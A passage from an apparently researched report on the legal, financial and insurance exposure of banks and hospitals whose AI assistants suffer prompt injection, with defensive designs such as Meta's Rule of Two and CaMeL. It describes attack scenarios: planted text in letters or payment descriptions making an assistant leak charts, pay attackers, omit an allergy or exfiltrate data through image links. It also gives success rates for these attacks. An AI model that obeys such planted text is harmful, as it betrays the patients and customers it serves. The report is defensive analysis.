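In January 2025 HHS proposed to remove most of this flexibility. Its draft would require encryption, multi-factor login and yearly penetration tests, with limited exceptions. HHS also said it expected organisations' risk analyses to cover AI tools that handle patient data. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

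The draft is still not law. HHS had projected a final rule for May 2026 but now lists the revision as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS hasn't changed its description of the rule, so the rule has been postponed, not withdrawn. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates don't bind the department and that the existing rule still applies. An auditor can treat the draft as a sign of what HHS considers good practice, but can't fail a hospital for not following it.

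### The provider and its vendors

Most providers will buy an assistant from an outside vendor. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a provider's behalf is a "business associate", and so is any subcontractor that does the same for that company. The vendor of an AI scribe is one, and the company that hosts the underlying language model usually is too if patient data reaches it. Business associates must follow the Security Rule themselves.

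The provider needs a written contract in which the vendor agrees to follow the rule, to bind its subcontractors and to report any security incident it becomes aware of. The rule counts attempted unauthorised access as a security incident, so on a literal reading the vendor should report failed injections as well as successful ones. The provider could use the failed ones to learn how often attackers try, so it is worth specifying in the contract how the vendor will report them.

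A vendor must also notify the provider of a breach. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the rule on timing, which treats a breach as discovered on the first day the vendor knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A vendor therefore can't delay its duty to notify by not reading its logs.

HHS's guidance and its regulations seem to conflict on whether the provider answers for the vendor's violations. On its website, HHS tells providers that they need not monitor their business associates and are not liable for what those associates do, though they must respond if they learn of a material violation. But 45 CFR 160.402(c) makes a provider liable for penalties when a business associate commits a violation while acting as the provider's agent, in the ordinary legal sense of a person or company acting for another.

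The two statements are compatible only if the vendor is an independent contractor. Whether it is depends on how much control the provider has over it, according to the website Health Information and the Law, which describes the draft version of section 160.402(c). A company that sells the same scribe to thousands of clinics is probably independent, while one that reconfigures an assistant on a hospital's daily instructions may be an agent. A hospital that takes closer control of its vendor to improve security may therefore also take on more of the liability.

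Freeman describes an ordinary vendor failure in which a company offering AI-powered tools left a database of 483,000 patients' information open to the public for more than a month in 2024. Cohen expected both the company and its healthcare client to face government investigations, and patients had already filed at least two proposed class actions against the company. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so such claims rely on other laws, mostly state laws.

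### Penalties

HHS can fine a provider or a business associate an amount that depends on how much it was at fault. eCFR's *§ 102.3 Penalty adjustment and table* lists the current amounts, which took effect on 28 January 2026 through HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). They remain in force because the White House budget office cancelled the next adjustment. According to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), a government shutdown had left the office without the inflation figure it needed.

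| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap under HHS's 2019 policy, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
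| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

Each cap covers all violations of the same provision in a calendar year. There are two sets of caps because HHS once read the statute as allowing the highest cap at every level of fault, then changed its interpretation. In its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019), HHS said it would apply the lower caps, adjusted for inflation, until further notice. It has never rewritten the regulation to match, which Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) calls curious. Adjusted at the same rate as the highest cap, the three lower caps would now be about $36,500, $146,000 and $365,000.

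If HHS counted each patient as one violation and found reasonable cause, the penalty for the 40 summaries would be at least 40 × $1,461 = $58,440. The maximum would be about $2.9 million without a cap, about $2.2 million under the regulation's cap, and about $146,000 under the 2019 policy's cap. A missing risk analysis would be a separate violation with its own cap.

### M.D. Anderson and the meaning of a failed safeguard

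A leak does not in itself prove that the provider broke the rules. Judge Andrew Oldham (2021) made this point in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 2012 and 2013 the cancer centre had a laptop stolen, and two of its researchers lost USB drives. The unencrypted devices held data on almost 35,000 people in total. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000. In court, the department conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000, and the court threw out the whole penalty.

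Two of the court's four reasons matter most for prompt injection. HHS had accused the centre of breaking the requirement for "a mechanism" to encrypt patient data. The court reasoned that three people's failure to encrypt their devices did not mean the centre had no mechanism, because it had an encryption policy and trained staff to use the encryption tools it gave them.

HHS had also accused the centre of disclosing patient data. Oldham held that disclosure requires the provider to act and someone outside it to receive the data. Having something stolen is not such an act, and HHS conceded that it couldn't prove anyone outside the centre had received the information.

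The other two reasons concerned the penalty. HHS had not penalised Cedars-Sinai, another health organisation, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients, and could not explain why it had treated the two cases differently. HHS had also applied the wrong yearly cap. Oldham treated the $100,000 cap for reasonable-cause violations as a limit set by Congress, which HHS could not exceed.

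This ruling could help the clinic with the 40 summaries less, because the clinic's own software sent the data to an outsider. Oldham added in a footnote that a provider can disclose information without knowing it, for instance by emailing it to the wrong John Doe. The clinic would reply that the attacker used the assistant to steal the records. HHS seems to have the better argument, because an employee whom a fraudster tricks into emailing records has still sent them. The attack on the AI scribe is closer to theft, because it exposed passwords that an intruder could have used to fetch records directly. No court appears to have ruled on either situation.

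The reasoning about "a mechanism" also depends on the wording of one requirement. The audit-log requirement is worded similarly, so a clinic with imperfect logs could rely on the case. But a risk analysis must be accurate and thorough, and security measures must be "sufficient" to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. HHS can use those provisions to question how good a safeguard was. A clinic with an injection filter has a mechanism but may still have given the assistant far too much access.

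The ruling also doesn't remove the duty to notify patients. The definition of a breach includes acquisition as well as disclosure, so a theft may be a reportable breach even if HHS can't penalise the provider for it under the disclosure rule.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain retains in a similar form, prohibits processing health data except on listed grounds such as medical care. Article 32 requires both the hospital and any vendor that processes data on its behalf to maintain security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and to test it regularly.

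The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate. The December 2023 ruling came after hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. But the court put the burden on the agency to prove that its measures were appropriate, whereas in a HIPAA penalty case HHS must prove the violation. The court also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can be grounds for compensation. A European hospital therefore has more reason than an American one to keep evidence of how it tested an assistant.

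Unlike HIPAA's, the GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised alteration. If a prompt injection makes an assistant change a dose in a patient's record, the hospital has a personal data breach even if nobody outside the hospital sees the record. It must tell the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must generally tell the patients if the risk is high. The theft of forty diagnoses would normally meet both tests.

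Breaching the security duty can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These limits double if the regulator finds a violation of the GDPR's basic principles, which include confidentiality. Regulators can fine vendors as well. In March 2025, Britain's data protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over security failures that preceded a ransomware attack.

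### When the advice is altered

Suppose hidden text in an imported record makes the assistant leave a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. No data has left the hospital. The Security Rule requires protection against improper alteration of records, and HHS considers physical harm when it sets a penalty. But the rule protects stored data, so it may not apply if the record is intact and only the summary is wrong.

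The patient would claim compensation under malpractice law. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury.

A doctor is usually judged against what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. A doctor who could have seen the allergy list with one click, and who knew that the assistant sometimes made mistakes, would have a weak defence. The defence would be stronger if the alteration were subtle, such as a slightly raised but plausible dose, or if the doctor could not reach the original record in an emergency. Malpractice law has no exception for advice from a computer, and the doctor remains responsible for the prescription.

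The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, but often not for that of independent doctors who practise there. In many states it can also be liable for its own negligence, even if the doctor did nothing wrong, for example if it bought an assistant without testing it or ignored warnings about imported documents.

The patient could sue the developer for negligence or, where a court accepts that software is a product, for product liability. The developer would argue that a trained clinician made the final decision and that its contract required the hospital to check the output. The contract may determine how the hospital and the developer share the cost, but it doesn't usually bind the patient.

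All three could blame the attacker. A deliberate crime by a stranger sometimes breaks the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and an injury. Courts are much less likely to accept this defence if the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against, so each published warning about prompt injection weakens it. Some states also let a jury assign part of the fault to an absent criminal, which could reduce what the hospital owes and leave the patient unable to recover that share.

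Requiring a clinician's approval is a common safeguard that could shift responsibility towards the doctor. Goh and colleagues suggest that a discharge assistant might prepare medication changes but update the medication list only after a clinician approves them. This is sensible, but it makes the clinician the last person who could have stopped the error. If the approval screen shows only the assistant's summary, the clinician has no real chance of noticing a missing allergy, and a court should give the approval little weight. The hospital would be in a better position if the screen showed the original entry beside the proposed change.

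No court appears to have applied these principles to advice altered by prompt injection. It is also unclear how much checking the standard of care requires when a hospital introduced the assistant so that its doctors wouldn't have to read the full record. The patient may also struggle to prove what happened. If the hospital doesn't keep the summary the doctor saw and the text the assistant read, an attack will look the same as an ordinary mistake by the model or the doctor.

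## Estimating the harm and the loss left with the institution

Anyone approving or insuring an assistant needs two figures. Total harm is everything that customers, patients and the institution lose when an attack works. Retained loss is what the institution itself still loses after vendors and insurers have paid. The two can differ greatly. If a hijacked assistant sends €2,000 of a customer's money to an attacker, the bank normally refunds it, but if the assistant tricks an EU customer into sending the money, the customer usually bears the loss. The harm is €2,000 in both cases, but a bank that counted only its own costs would record almost no loss in the second.

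### Listing the ways an attack could end

The estimate starts with a list of endings, each of which names who loses what. "The injection succeeds" is too vague, while "the assistant emails patients' summaries to an outsider" is specific enough. An application's reach and its ways out supply most of the list. Each ending then needs four estimates:

1. **People affected.** The institution's logs show how many people's assistants would read a planted text. A range of success rates turns that into a number of victims, and the application's reach sets the upper limit.
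2. **Loss per person.** This includes money, time, health and privacy.
3. **Reversibility.** A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a diagnosis.
4. **Time to detection.** An attack goes on finding victims until someone notices and stops it.

For losses of money, the four combine into one formula:

harm = people reached before detection × success rate × loss per person × share that nobody can recover

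The last term is easy to underestimate. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 22 percent of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41 percent the year before. Because this figure is a share of organisations rather than of money, it can't be used directly in the formula, but it is a good reason not to assume that most of the money will be recovered. The paper also reports that fraud with faked voices or video often takes less than 90 minutes, whereas older wire fraud took two or three days. A bank that reviews its assistant's behaviour once a day would detect an attack that fast too late to help many of the victims.

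| Ending | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a payment | Customers whose assistant reads the text | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Customers complain |
| Assistant shows a false warning | Those who also believe it | Sometimes | Later, because victims think they dealt with the bank |
| Assistant sends records outside | Any patient whose chart it can open | No | Perhaps never, unless someone checks outgoing traffic |
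| Assistant leaves an allergy out of a summary | One patient per summary | The summary yes, the injury often not | A patient is hurt and someone traces the cause |
| Hospital switches the assistant off after an attack | Everyone waiting for work it did | Partly | At once |

### Harm without an invoice

Some of the worst harm is never recorded as a financial cost. A patient may lose a job if an employer learns of their psychiatric history. When a hospital switches off an assistant that its wards depend on, discharges and test results may be delayed. Patients who hear of a leak may tell their doctors less, and bank customers may stop believing genuine warnings in the app.

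Leaving these harms out of the estimate because nobody knows their price values them at zero. Suppose one assistant costs a hospital €50,000 a year more than another but can expose only a hundredth as many charts. If the hospital counts only the postage on a notification letter as the cost of an exposed diagnosis, it will probably buy the cheaper assistant, and its patients will bear the extra risk. Some of these harms can also cost the institution money later. For example, EU courts can award compensation for the fear that exposed data will be misused.

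The estimator can keep such harms in their own units, such as charts exposed (with the most sensitive ones listed separately) or days of delayed care. The approver should see these numbers beside the money total. The estimator can also convert them to euros, but has to show the assumed price, because a choice such as €10 per exposed diagnosis would be enough to determine the outcome of most decisions. Lost trust is the hardest to estimate. A hospital could at least ask how many patients would refuse to let the assistant see their records after a publicised leak, and how refusing would affect their care.

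### One text, thousands of readers

Suppose an attacker sends 50,000 transfers to a bank's customers, all with the same hostile text in the description. Each transfer is two cents, the amount Blue41 used in its test of bunq's assistant, so the campaign costs €1,000. The bank's assistant reads 10,000 of the descriptions before the bank reacts, and each successful attack costs a customer €2,000 before any recovery.

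| Success rate | Victims | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | €100,000 |
| 60% | 6,000 | €12 million |

The lower rate is in line with the Gray Swan results for all attempts on the most resistant model, and the higher rate with those for proven attacks reused on other models. An attacker can open an account at the bank, try different texts on their own assistant, and send the 50,000 transfers only after finding a text that works. A careful attacker would therefore aim for the result in the 60 percent row.

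Averaging the two rows gives a figure that matches neither outcome. Suppose the bank believes that nine such campaigns in ten would use a text with a 0.5 percent success rate, and the tenth a text with a 60 percent rate. The average is 6.45 percent, or 645 victims and €1.29 million per campaign. But all 10,000 readings in a campaign are of the same text, so a campaign produces either about 50 victims or about 6,000. A reserve of €1.29 million would be far too large for nine campaigns in ten and would cover about 11 percent of the loss in the tenth. It would be sensible if each reading failed independently at the average rate, because the number of victims would then almost always fall between 570 and 720.

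Quick detection also matters most against the stronger campaign. Stopping it after 1,000 readings would cut the number of victims from 6,000 to 600. The weaker campaign would have only about five victims by then, and the bank might not have noticed a pattern.

Controls can also fail from a shared cause. Jagtiani and colleagues give the example of Zillow, an American property company that bought and resold houses using several models for valuation, bidding and resale. All the models were trained on the same data, so when the market slowed in 2021 they erred in the same direction, and the company reported losses of $881 million for the year. Nobody was attacking Zillow, but controls against prompt injection can fail together in the same way. If an assistant and its injection filter each miss one attack in 100, a bank can claim a combined miss rate of one in 10,000 only if the two fail independently,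 which they probably don't if both are built on the same language model.

The largest shared cause of loss is the underlying model, which lies outside any single institution. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list independent losses among the conditions for insuring a risk, because insurers can predict average losses over many policies only when the losses are independent. They regard dependence on a few underlying models as the one genuinely new problem AI poses for insurers, since a single model failure could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Chubb, a large insurer, also warns in its guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that AI makes losses more severe, more correlated and more uncertain.

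### The same attack on two hospital assistants

In the hospital version, an attacker gets the same hidden text into 1,000 referral letters, and clinicians have the assistant read 200 of them. At a 0.5 percent success rate the hospital should expect one hijack, and at 60 percent it should expect 120. One version of the assistant can open only the chart of the patient the letter concerns, while the other can search all 400,000 patients' charts the hospital holds.

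| Success rate | Patients exposed, one-chart assistant | Patients exposed, all-charts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 1 | Up to 400,000 |
| 60% | About 120 | Up to 400,000 |

For the one-chart assistant, a lower success rate reduces the harm in proportion. For the all-charts assistant, a single success may be enough to expose everyone. If the 200 readings are independent, the chance of at least one success at the lower rate is

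1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

So a model that resists this text 120 times better lowers the chance of a mass exposure only from near certainty to 63 percent. The 400,000 figure is a maximum, because the search tool may return few charts at a time and someone may notice the traffic. But the hospital should use a lower figure only if it has checked that those limits hold.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes a similar hypothetical in which a hospital chatbot leaks health data, and expects the hospital to need a forensic investigation, lawyers and notices to patients. If we assume that letters and a helpline cost €20 per patient, exposing every chart would cost €8 million before any fine or claim. Notifying 120 patients would cost €2,400, which is less than the investigation would cost.

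Restricting the assistant to one chart does much less to protect against altered advice. In the worse case, 120 patients could each have an allergy missing from their summary, and a single death would be a greater harm than the entire cost of postage.

### Expected loss and tail loss

Banks already estimate operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events such as fraud. They use expected loss, the average over many years, to set budgets and prices. They use tail loss, the loss in a very bad year, to decide how much capital or insurance they need. A common measure of tail loss is a percentile, such as the 99th, which the annual loss exceeds in no more than one year in 100.

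Suppose the bank in the transfer example sees a 20 percent chance of one such campaign in any year, and still thinks one campaign in ten would use the stronger text. Then 80 percent of years bring no loss, 18 percent bring a loss of €100,000, and 2 percent bring a loss of €12 million. The expected loss is

0.18 × €100,000 + 0.02 × €12,000,000 = €258,000 a year.

The 95th percentile of annual loss is €100,000, less than the expected loss, while the 99th is €12 million. A board that saw only the 95th percentile would not know that the large loss was possible. Another common measure, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, includes the large loss and is €4.86 million.

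All these results depend on the guess that one campaign in ten uses the stronger text. If only one in 40 did, the expected loss would fall to €79,500 and the 99th percentile from €12 million to €100,000. Nobody has the data to distinguish between these two rates, including insurers, who have little claims history for losses caused by AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

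Banks have relied on such figures before. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says that banks' models before the 2008 crisis underestimated how losses would move together under stress, and "confidently produced wrong results". International rules once let large banks calculate their operational-risk capital from their own estimate of a one-in-1,000-year loss. Regulators later abandoned that approach, partly because the models were complex and their results were hard to compare.

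Scenario analysis replaces the missing data with structured judgement. People from fraud, security and operations describe one severe but plausible event in detail, then estimate its size and frequency. The size estimate is usually more reliable, because logs record how many customers consult the assistant in an hour and payment limits cap what each can lose. The frequency is mostly a guess, often based on incidents people happen to remember. It is more honest to give a range than a single figure, and to check whether the decision changes within that range.

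The group can also work backwards from a loss the bank could not easily absorb. At €2,000 per victim and a 60 percent success rate, a €50 million loss takes about 42,000 readings. If the assistant processes that many incoming descriptions in a morning, the scenario deserves attention however unlikely it seems.

### What the vendor pays back

An institution that bought its assistant may recover part of its loss from the vendor. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, often only third-party claims, and a liability cap limits the vendor's total payout. American Banker's opinion piece asserts that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees and indemnify very little. It cites no contracts, so a buyer should read its own, but fee-based caps are common in software contracts.

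Such a cap does not depend on reach. If the bank pays €400,000 a year for its assistant, a 12-month cap would cover all of the €100,000 loss but only about 3 percent of the €12 million one. The bank needs to know whether the indemnity covers refunds it makes without being sued, and whether a higher cap applies to data breaches. The vendor must also be able to pay. A small company whose product fails at all its clients in the same week may owe more than its assets are worth, and its contract with the supplier of the underlying model probably caps that supplier's liability too.

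### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured individuals claim against a manufacturer without proving fault. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts can presume the defect or the link in some technically complex cases. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, under a recent correction to the text, the rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

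Software counts as a product, even if the customer uses it only through the cloud. A security weakness can make it defective, and an attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. No contract can exclude that liability towards the victim. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection. Its better argument is that the product wasn't defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide what that means for a type of software that nobody can make fully immune to such attacks.

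The directive covers a narrow range of damage, which excludes most of what a prompt injection would do at a bank.

| Result of the attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A customer loses €2,000 | No, because this is purely economic loss |
| A stranger reads a patient's diagnosis | Not by itself, though a data-protection claim remains possible |
| A patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes in principle, but a vendor may reply that this is really a privacy claim |
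| A patient has an allergic reaction after a falsified summary | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| An agent deletes someone's private files | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| An agent corrupts a hospital's records | Not the data, which the hospital uses professionally, but any resulting injury |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about money and points out that the directive therefore does not affect JPMorgan's warning that customers will bear losses caused by their agents.

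The directive does little to help an institution recover its own losses, because only individuals count as injured persons under it. It may even add to those losses, because a company that puts its name on a product, or develops one for its own use, counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own assistant may therefore have to compensate an injured patient even if it was not careless. It could then seek a contribution from the maker of a defective component, unless that maker was a small enterprise and the hospital had waived the right by contract. A hospital that uses a product under the vendor's name is better off, because the patient can claim directly from the vendor.

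Assistants already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which was written for physical goods. But a substantially modified assistant counts as a new product, even if the change arrives as a software update. A vendor that lets an existing scribe change prescriptions has probably made a substantial modification.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished, twelve had drafts, and five showed no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and may have to use the older rules for a while.

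The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules, so an estimate made now should not assume they will be adopted.

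### Which insurance policy responds

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigations, legal costs, system recovery and lost business after a security event, such as unauthorised access. A hijacked assistant may not clearly qualify, because it uses access that the institution gave it. Jeremy King called prompt injection a new grey area for this reason in a discussion published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). Leung and colleagues also raise the question of whether an injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. They use it as an example of "silent" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers AI nor excludes it.

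The insurer Coalition states that its breach-response cover would pay if an attacker used prompt injection to extract customer data. This statement is marketing material, and the policy wording determines what is covered, but an institution could usefully ask other insurers to match it. Claims Journal found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, though a few were discussing exclusions for a failure of one model that affects many policyholders at once. Insurers can also narrow cover through sublimits, which are lower caps within a policy. The broker Assured (2026) cites a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley had introduced sublimits for certain AI losses, such as regulatory fines.

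Many standard cyber policies exclude fraudulent transfers and leave them to crime insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). Crime policies may exclude them too unless the buyer adds an endorsement, a change to the standard terms. Even with the endorsement, some insurers require an employee to confirm any change of bank details by a separate call or email. If an agent pays a false invoice without that confirmation, its owner could lose the money and have no insurance cover for the loss.

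Professional insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for harm caused by faulty services or advice. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, who thinks this insurance may cover some incorrect chatbot answers. But the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the exclusion as removing cover for almost any use of AI, including failing to recognise AI content from someone else.

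General liability insurance, which covers injuries to the public, changed in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI:

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
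| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover |

"Personal and advertising injury" in these policies includes some publications that violate a person's privacy. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses. An assistant that summarises charts meets that definition. Insurance Journal reported in July that more insurers were filing to use the forms, but nobody yet knew how many would, so an institution has to check its own policy for them at each renewal.

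Fenwick, a law firm, observes that insurers are resolving the old ambiguity about AI coverage more often by excluding AI than by expressly covering it. If an assistant combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, Leung and colleagues think its owner needs better controls before insurance makes sense. A buyer can check its coverage by sending its broker the list of ways an incident could end and asking in writing which policy would pay for each.

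The transfer example shows how much the bank can recover. Suppose the assistant sent the payments itself, so the bank refunds everyone. The bank recalls 10 percent of the money. Its vendor accepts liability up to the €400,000 cap. Its insurer pays losses above €500,000, with a €2 million sublimit for AI fraud.

| | 50 victims | 6,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to customers | €100,000 | €12,000,000 |
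| Recalled payments | −€10,000 | −€1,200,000 |
| Vendor | −€90,000 | −€400,000 |
| Insurer | €0 | −€2,000,000 |
| Retained loss | €0 | €8,400,000 |

The bank recovers all of the smaller loss, which it could easily have afforded, but only 30 percent of the larger loss, which it could not. If the insurer refuses to pay because nobody gained unauthorised access, the retained loss in the second column rises to €10.4 million.

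## Limiting what a successful injection can do

An institution can make its model better at ignoring hostile text, or it can build the application so that a hijacked model has little power. Most will do some of each, but only the second approach can rule out a particular loss. Training and filters lower the chance that an attack works, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with 100. If a bank's payment service accepts only payees that the customer has already saved, the assistant can't pay a stranger, however many times an attacker tries.

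Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that agents should be designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this goal with current language models, and recommend building narrower agents for particular jobs.

### Controls that the model can't change

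A control of this kind has to run in ordinary software after the model has produced its output. A €500 payment limit written in the prompt is only more text for the model to process, but a check in the payment service rejects a €501 payment whatever the model wrote.

The most valuable control limits the model's access to the records of the logged-in customer, or of the patient whose chart is open. The server takes the person's identity from the login session and adds it to every database query, so the model can request recent transactions but can't specify another customer's account. Many assistants instead use one service account that can open everything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Per-person access guarantees that one hijacked session exposes at most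 one person, but it doesn't protect that person.

Read-only tools guarantee that the assistant can't move money or alter a record, provided the database itself rejects changes from the account the tools use. A tool that runs any database command the model writes is not read-only, even if it is labeled that way.

If an assistant must make payments, the bank can restrict it to saved payees and cap the amount. The cap should apply to the daily total, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. In the earlier example of 6,000 victims losing €2,000 each, a daily cap of €200 and detection within two days would reduce the loss from €12 million to at most €2.4 million. A delay before money leaves the account helps only if someone uses that time to check the payment, so the bank has to notify the customer through a channel the assistant can't alter.

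Links and images need their own control. Many chat windows display an image by fetching it from a web address. A hijacked model can write an address on the attacker's server that contains the customer's balance, and the customer's browser sends the balance there when it loads the image, without a click. The application can prevent this by showing the model's output as plain text or by loading images only from a fixed list of sites. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that an agent visit only web addresses from trusted sources, and none it has constructed itself.

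Finally, the customer can approve each payment on a separate screen. The payment system should fill in this screen from the order it is about to execute, so that the customer sees the real payee, account and amount. If the model writes the payment details shown on the screen, an attacker can make it describe a rent payment while the order pays someone else. Even with accurate details on the screen, the customer may approve a payment without reading them.

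### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule helps an approver decide which controls an application needs. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted text
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only if a person approves its actions or the developer provides another reliable check. An agent may also change which of the three it has partway through a task. For example, it could research a question on the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

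The rule is quick to apply, and it would have flagged the AI scribe that read imported letters, held cloud passwords and could send web requests. But it would allow an assistant that only reads transactions and answers questions, which is all the attacker needed at bunq. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta counts among the less serious results of an injection. That ranking is wrong for a bank whose app displays a fraudster's message, and even more so for a hospital whose assistant omits an allergy.

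### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe more detailed patterns for arranging an application that needs untrusted text, private data and the power to act.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
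| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Corrupt the values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which may call a reader | The same |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps before the deletion |

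A fixed plan can still permit too much. In one case study, a file assistant commits to using only the search and move commands. Planted text can make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A hospital assistant that commits to searching charts and sending email has the same weakness.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops the code-then-execute pattern furthest. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains its parts clearly. Suppose a bank customer types, "Pay Anna back for dinner, she sent me the amount," and Anna is a saved payee.

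1. A planning model sees only the customer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches Anna's last message, extracts the amount and pays it to her saved account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message. The planning model never sees it.
3. The interpreter gives the message to a reading model, which has no tools and must return a number.
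4. The interpreter tags the number with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the number inherits the tags.
5. Before the payment goes out, a policy written by the bank checks the payee, the amount and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The bank might, for instance, require the customer to confirm any amount that came from a message.

If the message also contains an order to send €2,000 to another account, only the reading model receives it, and that model can't send anything. At worst, it can return 2,000 instead of the 20 in the message. The program would still pay Anna, and the policy would still require the customer to confirm.

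Developers of such defences usually test them on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. It blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop.

Later measurements showed a larger drop in the share of tasks CaMeL completes when its policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands, who have built a rival system, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). With the policies off, it completed 67 to 71 percent of the runs, depending on the model. With them on, it completed 37.5 percent. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, but a bank would soon switch the policies off if its assistant failed at more than half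 of its customers' requests.

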